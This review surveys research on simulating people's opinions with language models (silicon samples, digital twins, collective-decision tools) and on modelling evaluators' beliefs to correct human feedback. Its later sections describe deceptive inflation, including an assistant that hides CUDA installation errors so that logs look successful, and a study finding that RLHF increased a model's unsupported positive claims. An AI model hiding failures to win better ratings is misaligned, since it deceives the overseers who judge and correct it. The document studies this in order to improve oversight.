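Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) began this approach in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a short first-person "backstory" built from a real survey participant's answers, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican". The main test used participants from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each backstory contained up to ten facts, including race, age, party, ideology, church attendance and state. The model completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers counted a Republican vote if the model gave the Republican candidate a probability above 0.5.

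Argyle and colleagues call the resulting set of answers a silicon sample. The method deals with one obvious problem, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

and the researchers take P(B), the mix of backstories, from a representative survey instead of from the model. Suppose a candidate has the support of 30 per cent of city dwellers and 60 per cent of rural people, and the model has learned both figures correctly. If city dwellers wrote 80 per cent of its training text, its overall estimate would be 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 per cent. With backstories from a population that is half rural, the estimate would be 45 per cent. The correction does nothing if the model is wrong about how rural people vote.

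GPT-3's predicted vote matched the participant's in 85 per cent of cases for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020. It matched for 97 per cent of strong partisans in each year, but their votes are easy to predict from a backstory that states their party. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched for 59, 62 and 53 per cent, where random guessing would match about half. GPT-3's estimate of the Republican share of the whole sample was off by 1 point in 2012, 5 points in 2016 and 6 points in 2020. Errors of 5 or 6 points are large for a poll of a close election.

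In another test, the model listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as real respondents had done. Evaluators thought a person had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of the model's. They correctly guessed the party of the respondent, or of the person the model was answering as, from 60 per cent of the human lists but only 53 per cent of the model's. In a third test, the model predicted one of a participant's survey answers from eleven others, and the associations between answers were close to those in the real survey data.

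Argyle and colleagues claimed to reproduce how a group's answers are distributed, not to match individuals, and later evidence for that claim has been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which telling the model the respondent's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. It also cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted groups for others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of producing silicon samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the results of both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

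### A long survey record

A digital twin is a model built from one real person's data to predict that person's answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them. Over four rounds, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering more than 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic choices, and included replications of classic experiments on judgement.

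The researchers set aside 88 of the questions, mostly from the experiments, and converted the rest of each person's record into plain text listing each question, its options and the answer. They gave this text to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it to answer the 88 questions as that person. The participants answered these 88 questions again in the fourth round, at least two weeks later, which measured test-retest consistency, or how closely people reproduce their own answers.

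For an answer on a scale, the score is

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / range of the scale

so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. For questions with two options, the score is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The twins averaged 71.7 per cent and the participants' own second answers 81.7 per cent. Toubia and colleagues therefore report that the twins reached about 88 per cent of the human benchmark.

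That ratio overstates the twins' performance, because random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, already 72 per cent of the human benchmark. The twins covered 56 per cent of the distance between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. The researchers tried over a dozen variations, including a larger model, a summary in place of the full record, and step-by-step reasoning, and nearly all scored between 68 and 72 per cent.

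As a group, the twins clearly reproduced eight of the 15 effects that appeared among the human participants in the experiments. One they missed was that people judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably when the patient survived. The twins approved of the decision either way.

Records collected for other purposes can also be used to build twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asked each respondent more than 900 questions in 2023. The twins answered 183 held-out questions with up to 78.8 per cent accuracy. Giving the model the raw questions and answers worked better than a written portrait of the person, and adding more of the record brought diminishing gains. High accuracy on a scale does not show that a twin captures how one person differs from another. When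 Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put new questions to the Twin-2K-500 participants and their twins, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with the participants' answers.

### A two-hour interview

An interview lets people say what matters to them, including things a survey researcher might not have thought to ask about. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each. The system followed an existing script that began with the person's life story, and it asked its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

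For each prediction, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Researchers and a language model looked for survey questions that repeated something from the interview, and removed 27. Participants took the survey again after two weeks. The score is the share of 150 questions on which the model chose the same option as the person.

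| What the prediction is based on | Answers matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7 |
| Demographic profile | 60.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Using a demographic profile predicted people's answers about one percentage point more accurately than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview improved accuracy by ten points over that baseline, which is half of the gap between the baseline and people's consistency with their own answers.

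Other papers quote different figures for this study. Toubia and colleagues cite agents that were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own retest, and Kinzinger and Hartmann cite 83 per cent for the interview and 86 per cent for the interview and survey together. Those figures come from earlier versions of the work, which Park and colleagues have since rerun with Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September 2026. Dividing the figures in the table gives 87 per cent for the interview, 92 per cent for the combination, and 75 per cent for the most common answer, which uses no information about the person. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) noted that the right baseline for the original 85 per cent was unclear, because general knowledge of typical answers does much better than chance.

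Park and colleagues examined where the interview's advantage comes from. The transcript stated the answer to about one question in ten and allowed the answer to be inferred for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript (67.1 per cent) or replaced it with a bullet-point summary (68.7 per cent). So the interview helps mainly by providing relevant facts and opinions, and a person's way of speaking adds little.

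The advantage did not extend to behaviour with money at stake. In five economic games, such as dividing a sum with a stranger, models given both the interview and the survey predicted people's choices no better than models given a demographic profile, and no prompted model did better than predicting the average choice. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after the study was designed and the data collected.

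### Fine-tuning on many people's answers

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged and put information about the person into its prompt. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, instead trained models on their SocSci210 dataset, which contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. Each training example contains a short demographic profile, what the person saw in the experiment, the question and the person's answer. One might describe a conservative 42-year-old woman who saw a headline about young people's lack of savings, then ask how worried she is about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7.

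Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log P(r | q)

where r is the real answer and q is everything else in the example. The loss is 1.61 if the model gave the real answer a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave it 0.5. People with the same profile often answer differently. If 70 per cent of them say yes, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The training therefore rewards the model for learning how a group's answers are spread.

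Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. They compared predicted and real distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance for one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell 26 per cent, from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o, a larger model without this training, scored 0.174. Spreading answers evenly over the scale scored 0.203, slightly better than the untrained Qwen model. A fresh sample of the human answers would have scored about 0.125.

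Accuracy on individuals fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent in the same test, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a third of a group answers 3, a third 4 and a third 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and nothing in their profiles predicts who will give which answer. A model that predicts 4 for everyone is off by 0.67 points on average and scores 89 per cent for accuracy, but its simulated group is unanimous. A model that draws 3, 4 or 5 at random matches the group's distribution of answers, but is off by 0.89 points on average and scores 85 per cent. The second model is therefore better for studying how divided the public is, although the first gives closer guesses for individuals.

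Training the model instead to prefer a person's real answer to that of someone with a different profile raised individual accuracy slightly, to 74.0 per cent, but improved the predicted distribution of answers less. When the model had been trained on other versions of the same experiment, it predicted the distribution of answers to a new version far better (0.063, against 0.219 before training). This suggests that fine-tuning helps most with questions close to the training data. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, uses the same approach for laboratory tasks.

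Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. The model matched 75.2 per cent of a new person's answers when it had that person's interview and survey record, but only 62.2 per cent when it had a demographic profile. Training on other people's answers made up for very little of the missing information about the person.

### How simulated groups differ from real ones

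Many errors about individuals point in the same direction, so they do not all cancel out across a group. Park and colleagues compared simulated and real samples on several measures, using Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
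| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The first row shows answers that are too close to the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found the same in three of four public datasets, where the spread of predictions for a typical question was 49 to 63 per cent of the human spread. In the fourth, which contains Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 predictions, it was 99 per cent, so newer models are not always better on this measure.

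One cause is how models trained to follow instructions choose an answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model correctly said that answers should split 70 to 30 per cent between two options, but picked the same option all 200 times it was asked to choose one. A silicon sample built from such calls would be unanimous. Asking for the percentages avoids this, but it produces only a description of the group, with no simulated individuals.

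The next three rows show simulated people who are too consistent. Converse found that the public's opinions were much more loosely connected than politicians' opinions. A simulated public is more like his politicians, with each person's opinions following from their ideology. An AI system that relied on it would predict that a conservative user holds the full set of conservative beliefs, including many the user rejects. The interview and survey record closed about 60 per cent of the gap on these measures, but the simulated opinions were still more tightly connected than real ones.

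Simulated samples can also lean politically to one side. In *Twin-2K-500*, about 45 per cent of the human participants supported increasing deportations, while 74 per cent of their twins opposed it. With a newer model, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right. Peng and colleagues list another problem, representation bias, in which twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In Park and colleagues' survey test, the accuracy gap between political groups was 7.9 points when the model was given a demographic profile and 5.2 when it was given the interview and survey record. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistent people's own answers were over two weeks, so the remaining gap may reflect the people more than the model.

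The distortion that matters most for a belief model is that twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they represent. Toubia and colleagues asked people how many African countries belong to the United Nations after showing them a high or a low number. The people's estimates moved towards the number they had seen, but nearly all the twins (98.8 per cent) gave the correct answer, 54. Another question offered a vaccine that kills 5 per cent of those who take it but prevents a flu that kills 10 per cent. About 45 per cent of the people refused it, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. Such twins attribute the language model's own answers to people who believe something else. Park and colleagues found a similar problem in their economic games, where the simulated choices were closer than the real ones to those that earn the most money, and the interviews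 did not reduce it.

The wording and layout of a question also influence the model's answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe an experiment by Brucks and Toubia with 5,760 answers from GPT-4. The model chose the first option 63 per cent of the time, and an option labelled B over one labelled C 74 per cent of the time. When symbols replaced the letters, the first option's share fell to 54 per cent. Order and wording influence people too, but not necessarily in the same way. Researchers also have to choose the model, how random its answers are, how much demographic detail to include and how to present the scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines these four choices because each could change how well a silicon sample matches real data, and a researcher could pick the combination with the most convenient result.

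### Predicted opinions in collective decisions

If a company wanted the public to decide how far its chatbot should adapt to each user's opinions, there would be more possible wordings of the policy than anyone could vote on. Two research projects have used language models to predict what people would think of statements they had not yet seen, and have chosen statements partly based on those predictions.

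*Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, describes a procedure with two operations. One writes a statement that a given set of people would like, and the other predicts how much a particular person would like a given statement. Fish and colleagues prove what the procedure guarantees if both operations work perfectly, then test how well a language model can perform them.

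The guarantee concerns a short list of statements that together represent everyone. With 100 people and five statements, the procedure matches 20 people to each statement. The list fails if at least 20 people would all rate another statement at, say, 4 out of 5 or higher, while each of them rates their own matched statement below 4. To avoid this, the procedure first looks for the statement with the strongest support from 20 people, measured by the lowest rating among the 20 who like it most. It matches those people to the statement and repeats the search with the remaining 80. A minority of 20 people who agree with one another therefore gets its own statement, whereas five separate majority votes could give every statement to the same 51 people.

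Fish and colleagues used the procedure on a survey about how chatbots should personalise their answers, and 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the guarantee held, because people also give high ratings to bland statements that few would reject.

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes a statement that the members of a small group can share. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each participant writes an opinion on a question of public policy, and a language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates, and a simulated election combines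 the predicted rankings to choose one. The participants then write criticisms of the chosen statement, which the system uses to draft a revised version.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin, and views within groups tended to move closer together. The researchers replicated the findings in an online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population. The comparison with human mediators tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how accurate the predicted rankings were.

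This system's predictions are probably easier to make than a demographic twin's, because the model has read what the person thinks about the question at issue. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, a related opinion improved predictions much more than a profile alone did. But any tendency to predict the average answer would still do harm. Suppose three people in a group of five prefer statement A to statement B, although most people in the country prefer B. A model that gives everyone the typical ranking would wrongly report that the group unanimously prefers B.

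### Predicted opinions and consent

Correctly predicting someone's opinion is not the same as getting their consent. A woman who knows her neighbour would lend her his car still needs to ask before she takes it, because he has to give consent himself and can refuse, set conditions or change his mind. A digital twin built from last year's interview also leaves out whatever the person would have learned from hearing the other side, which is much of the point of deliberating.

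Few people object when elected politicians act on guesses about what their constituents think, but voters can remove a politician who guesses badly. People would need a comparable power over a model that answers on their behalf, such as the right to see its predictions and overrule them.

Defenders can also limit what the predictions decide. In the Habermas Machine, the predictions only determine which drafts the group sees, and real people then judge and criticise those drafts. This answers most of the objection, but a draft that the model wrongly scores low never reaches the people who would have liked it.

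People who would never take part are a harder case. For a single question, telephoning a few dozen of them would be better than predicting their opinions, though prediction may seem fairer than ignoring them. Across 164 outcomes, the average answer of Peng and colleagues' twins differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculate that this makes it roughly as good an estimate as the average of ten real people. The argument for prediction is stronger when there are thousands of possible wordings, too many to ask people about.

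Organisers could check the predictions by asking real people a random selection of the questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that real answers can correct an error in the predicted average but cannot supply information about individuals that the predictions never contained. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Such a check could support a claim that 60 per cent of the public favours a policy. It would do much less to support a claim that a list of five statements represents a particular minority, because that depends on correctly predicting who belongs to the minority and what they would accept.

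## Using a model of the evaluator's beliefs to interpret human feedback

When people rate an AI system's work, they give their real opinions, but those opinions can rest on a false belief about what the system did. In one case, evaluators thought a robot hand had grasped an object when it was only hovering in front of the camera. Leon Lang and his co-authors have worked out what an AI system learns from such ratings, and when a model of the evaluator's beliefs could correct the ratings.

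### Training on what the evaluator thinks happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log. If the assistant tries to install CUDA in the ordinary way and fails, the log shows an error. If it adds an instruction that discards error messages, a failure leaves no trace in the log, just as if it had skipped CUDA.

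Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluator values a working installation at 10, a skipped one at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −8. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is a 0.25 chance of a hidden failure and a 0.75 chance that the assistant skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2, which is better than the −5 for a visible error.

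| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs in the ordinary way | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Training on this evaluator's judgements would teach the assistant to hide errors, even though ordinary installation is better. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If the evaluator believed that a silent log had more than a 0.625 chance of hiding a failure, they would rate it below a log with a visible error.

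In the general model, a trajectory s is everything that happened, G(s) is its true value to the evaluator, and o is what the evaluator observes. B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. What the evaluator saw then looks worth

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

and the evaluator prefers o to another observation o′ with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [V(o) − V(o′)]))

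where β sets how reliably the evaluator picks whichever looks better. With β = 1, the evaluator in the example would choose the silent log over the visible error 95 per cent of the time. Standard RLHF uses the same formula with G(s) in place of V(o), as if the evaluator had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, it learns how good each trajectory looks and trains the system to look good.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

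Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad result by comparing a policy with a reference policy. The overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which a policy's trajectories look better than they are, counting zero for any that look worse. The underestimation error, E⁻, likewise measures how much trajectories look worse than they are.

Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy gives the evaluator a more inflated picture than the reference policy does (a higher E⁺) and also looks better overall. Hiding errors meets this definition relative to ordinary installation, because E⁺ rises from 0 to 3 and the apparent value rises from 2.5 to 4. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

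Overjustification occurs when a policy has a lower E⁻ than the reference but is truly worth less. The paper's example is an assistant that installs NumPy, a mathematics package, with a program that logs only errors. The log is silent whether the installation succeeds or is skipped, so the evaluator can't tell which happened. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 0.6 chance of meaning success, so it looks worth 6. The assistant could print a long log that proves the installation succeeded, but having to read it reduces the value by 1. That looks worth 9, so training favours it over a silent success, which is truly worth 10. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next steps.

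Their main theorem concerns a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and a policy that looks best but isn't truly best. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the policy that is actually best, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

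The theorem assumes that each trajectory always produces the same observation, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best. The theorem does not apply if a truly best policy also looks best. It extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on the same comparisons without building a separate reward model.

Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who is an ideal Bayesian reasoner and knows exactly how the assistant behaves would not be fooled on average, so the assistant's apparent value would equal its true value. For example, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure worth −8. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. They are especially hard to meet during training, because the assistant's behaviour keeps changing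 and the evaluator would have to keep updating their beliefs about it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured something like deceptive inflation in Llama-3-8b, a small open language model. The model made explicitly positive claims that the facts did not support more often after RLHF. The rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent where the truth was unknown and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent where it was negative. These increases fit the theory, but they do not show that evaluators' false beliefs caused them.

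### What feedback reveals when the modeller knows the beliefs

If evaluators see everything and follow the choice formula, their comparisons determine the value of every trajectory up to an added constant, which doesn't affect what the system should do. Lang and colleagues ask how much the comparisons still determine when evaluators see only part of what happened but the learning algorithm knows their beliefs, B, exactly.

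Some information about the evaluator's values cannot be recovered from their feedback. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Their choices then reveal only the average value of the two. The average is 10 if both are worth 10, but also if a success with hidden errors is worth 30 and an ordinary success is worth −10. Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, a learning algorithm could settle on the second pair of values and train the assistant to hide errors.

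The paper calls such undetectable differences the ambiguity. Formally,

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Ker B, the kernel of the belief matrix, contains every change to the values of trajectories that cancels out in the evaluator's expectations, as +20 and −20 do above. The matrix Γ adds up the rewards at each moment in a trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every set of trajectory values that these sums can produce. A change is part of the ambiguity if it belongs to both. In the NumPy example, one change cancels out in the evaluator's expectations, but no assignment of rewards to moments could produce it, so the ambiguity is zero and the feedback determines the values.

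Lang and colleagues checked this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation tasks. Standard RLHF did not learn the best policy in any of them. A version that knew the evaluator's beliefs learned the best policy in three. In the fourth, its policy still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes too, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as expected, but the researchers gave the algorithm the exact probabilities of the simulated evaluator's choices, and nobody knows those probabilities for a person.

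Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief matrix causes an at most proportional error in the inferred values. The multiplier is larger when the feedback only barely determines the values. When there is ambiguity, correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring them. They construct a case where this happens with some value functions that fit the feedback perfectly.

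The larger obstacle is the size of B, which must contain a probability for every possible trajectory after every possible observation. People do not form beliefs about the whole state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling their expectations about the features that matter to them.

### Features, and beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop that suggestion. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully assess. Their belief model has four parts:

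- The features are the aspects of the system's behaviour that the evaluator's values depend on, such as whether a program works.
- The ontology gives the amount of each feature that each trajectory really contains. As a matrix Λ, it has a row for each trajectory and a column for each feature.
- The feature belief function gives the amount of each feature that the evaluator thinks is present, given what they observed. As a matrix E, it has a row for each observation.
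- The valid reward objects are the sets of weights on the features that the modeller allows as possible descriptions of the evaluator's values.

If R lists the evaluator's weights, the true values of the trajectories are ΛR and the evaluator's feedback is ER. The feedback can misstate the true values because E can differ from Λ, but standard RLHF in effect treats the two matrices as equal.

Two sets of valid weights give the same feedback if they differ by a set of weights that E turns into zeros. When the valid weights form a linear subspace (so that adding or scaling valid weights gives valid weights), the ambiguity is

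ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ valid weights)

The modeller finds all the weights that make no difference to the feedback, then uses the ontology to work out how they change the true values. The 2024 result is the special case in which the features are the separate states of the environment. Λ is then Γ and E is B × Γ, so the weights that E maps to zero are the rewards whose totals fall in ker B. Their image under Γ is ker B ∩ im Γ, as before.

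### Alice's four stories

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reader called Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. Her beliefs about the stories imply that her weights on four features are −2, 2, 1 and −1. The features and beliefs below are invented to give the same numbers. Alice dislikes gore, likes humour, likes suspense a little and dislikes clichés a little.

| Story | Gore | Humour | Suspense | Clichés | Alice's rating |
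|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The four columns of features are the matrix E, and each row gives an equation for the unknown weights g, h, s and c:

g + c = −3

h + c = 1

g + h = 0

h + 2s = 4

The third equation gives h = −g, so the second becomes −g + c = 1. Adding this to the first gives 2c = −2, so c = −1. Then g = −2, h = 2 and s = 1, which are Alice's weights.

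Suppose that story 2 contains a gory scene that Alice skipped. Its true features are gore 1, humour 1 and clichés 1, so it is worth −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 to her, although she rated it 1. A system that assumed she had noticed everything would replace the second equation with g + h + c = 1. The solution would be g = −4, h = 4, s = 0 and c = 1. One skipped scene would lead the system to conclude that Alice likes clichés and doesn't care about suspense. Every weight would be wrong, not just the one for gore, because the four equations share their unknowns.

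When E contains Alice's actual beliefs, the system infers her weights correctly and can then use Λ to give story 2 its true value of −1, which is the value Alice would have given it if she had read the scene. This requires information about which scene she skipped.

### A vulnerability that the evaluator missed

Lang and Forré's other example is a code vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator rates three programs and Program 2 has a security hole.

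| Program | Works | Readable | Vulnerable (as the evaluator believes) | Vulnerable (in fact) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The matrices are

E = [1 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0]

Λ = [1 1 0; 1 0 1; 0 1 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. The ratings give a weight of 3 for working and 2 for readability. The third column of E contains only zeros, so the weight v on vulnerability could be anything. The weights (0, 0, v) make no difference to the feedback, but Λ turns them into (0, v, 0). Program 2 is therefore really worth 3 + v, and the ratings place no limit on it.

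The system has a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs and can detect the vulnerability, but it has no evidence of how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities. If v were 10, the system should add vulnerabilities to every program.

Rating one more program can reduce the ambiguity to zero. Program 4 works, is hard to read and has a vulnerability that the evaluator recognises, and it gets a rating of −7. The new row of E is (1, 0, 1), so 3 + v = −7 and v = −10. Program 2 is therefore also worth −7, although the evaluator gave it 3 and may never learn of its vulnerability.

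Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when its ambiguity is zero. The evaluator's beliefs must vary enough across the examples to reveal every weight that affects the true values, but the evaluator needn't be right about most of the programs. Restricting the valid weights can also remove ambiguity. If the modeller knew that the evaluator minds a vulnerability exactly as much as a crash, ratings of programs that crash would determine v without program 4.

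The people who collect feedback could plant a few flaws that evaluators are sure to notice, such as a vulnerability with a warning beside it. This would not work for harms that evaluators can't recognise even when someone points them out.

### Covering a belief model that nobody knows exactly

Alice's features and beliefs were known in the example, but a real modeller has neither. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. The modeller can use a larger belief model, with its own features, as long as it covers the evaluator's. A model with ontology Λ′ and feature beliefs E′ covers one with Λ and E if some linear translation Φ of the weights satisfies

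Λ = Λ′Φ and E = E′Φ

Suppose an evaluator thinks of programs only in terms of their "riskiness", which is the number of files a program deletes without asking plus the number of messages it sends without asking. The larger model has separate features for deletions and messages. If the evaluator's weight on riskiness is −4, Φ gives each of these features a weight of −4. Both models then give the same feedback and the same true values, although only the larger one distinguishes the two kinds of harm.

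The modeller needs to know only that Φ exists and produces valid weights in the larger model, not what Φ is. If the larger model is also complete, any weights R′ that reproduce the feedback will give the right values. By covering, the translated weights ΦR also reproduce the feedback, so E′(R′ − ΦR) = 0. Completeness then implies that R′ and ΦR give the same true values, so Λ′R′ = Λ′ΦR = ΛR.

Covering trades off against completeness. Adding features makes the model more likely to include everything the evaluator cares about, but the feedback then has to determine more weights. If a thousand features vary independently across trajectories and the modeller does not restrict the weights, the model needs at least a thousand examples with suitably different beliefs. If there is even one feature that evaluators never perceive, the model stays incomplete however many examples there are.

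### Taking the features from a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. As it processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, called internal representations, that carry information about far more features than a person could list. Lang and Forré make what they call a preliminary proposal to adapt such a model so that these representations mimic an evaluator's beliefs.

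The modeller would give the adapted model only what the evaluator saw and treat the model's internal numbers as the evaluator's feature beliefs, E′. They would then find weights on those numbers that reproduce the evaluator's ratings. Next, they would give the model a full record of what the AI system did, use the internal numbers it produces as a stand-in for the ontology, Λ′, and apply the same weights to them. The resulting scores would replace the original ratings in training the AI system.

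With a foundation model's features, nobody has to write down the evaluator's features by hand. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to explicit models of evaluators' beliefs because these models need hand-specified belief states, which don't transfer to open-ended tasks. A foundation model's features might answer that objection if they cover the evaluator's features.

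Covering requires two things of them. First, the same translation has to work for both matrices, so a number that tracks vulnerability when the model reads the full record must track the evaluator's belief in vulnerability when the model stands in for the evaluator. Adapting the model could easily disturb this match. Second, the adapted model must leave out what the evaluator doesn't know, which may be harder. If it detects the vulnerability in program 2 and represents it as part of the evaluator's beliefs, the equations for programs 2 and 4 become 3 + v = 3 and 3 + v = −7. These contradict each other, and the best compromise is v = −5. The system would conclude that the evaluator minds vulnerabilities half as much as they do or, without program 4, that the evaluator doesn't mind them at all.

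Toubia and colleagues' digital twins made this kind of mistake when they answered correctly for people who did not know the answer. Those twins relied on prompts, whereas Lang and Forré propose adapting the model itself, which might work better. But their proposal is meant for cases where the evaluator lacks knowledge, so a test would have to measure whether the adapted model reproduces people's mistakes and not just their correct beliefs.

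### Linear values

The scheme assumes that an evaluator's values are a weighted sum of features, but many values are not. For example, a vulnerability may matter a great deal in a program that handles passwords and hardly at all in an offline game. The modeller can keep the weighted sum by adding a feature for "vulnerable and handles passwords", but the number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and each needs its own evidence.

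A less obvious problem is that evaluators may penalize uncertainty more than the model predicts. With a weight of −10 on vulnerability, the model predicts that a 0.1 chance of a hole lowers the rating by 1. Cautious evaluators might take off 5 for any program they could not confirm was safe. Training would then produce a weight of −50, which overstates how bad a known vulnerability is. Lang and colleagues concede that their choice formula does not describe people accurately, but argue that the assumption is optimistic, so real problems are likely to be at least as bad as those they prove.

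### Known beliefs

A modeller cannot in general learn an evaluator's beliefs from the same feedback that the beliefs are meant to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already made this likely, since it shows that behaviour doesn't separate people's values from their errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows how the problem arises in the comparisons used for RLHF. He models the log odds of choosing one answer over another (the logarithm of the odds) as

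log odds = η + attention × Δ

where Δ is the real difference in value, as the evaluator would judge it after taking in everything relevant. Attention measures how well the evaluator detects that difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the more confident one.

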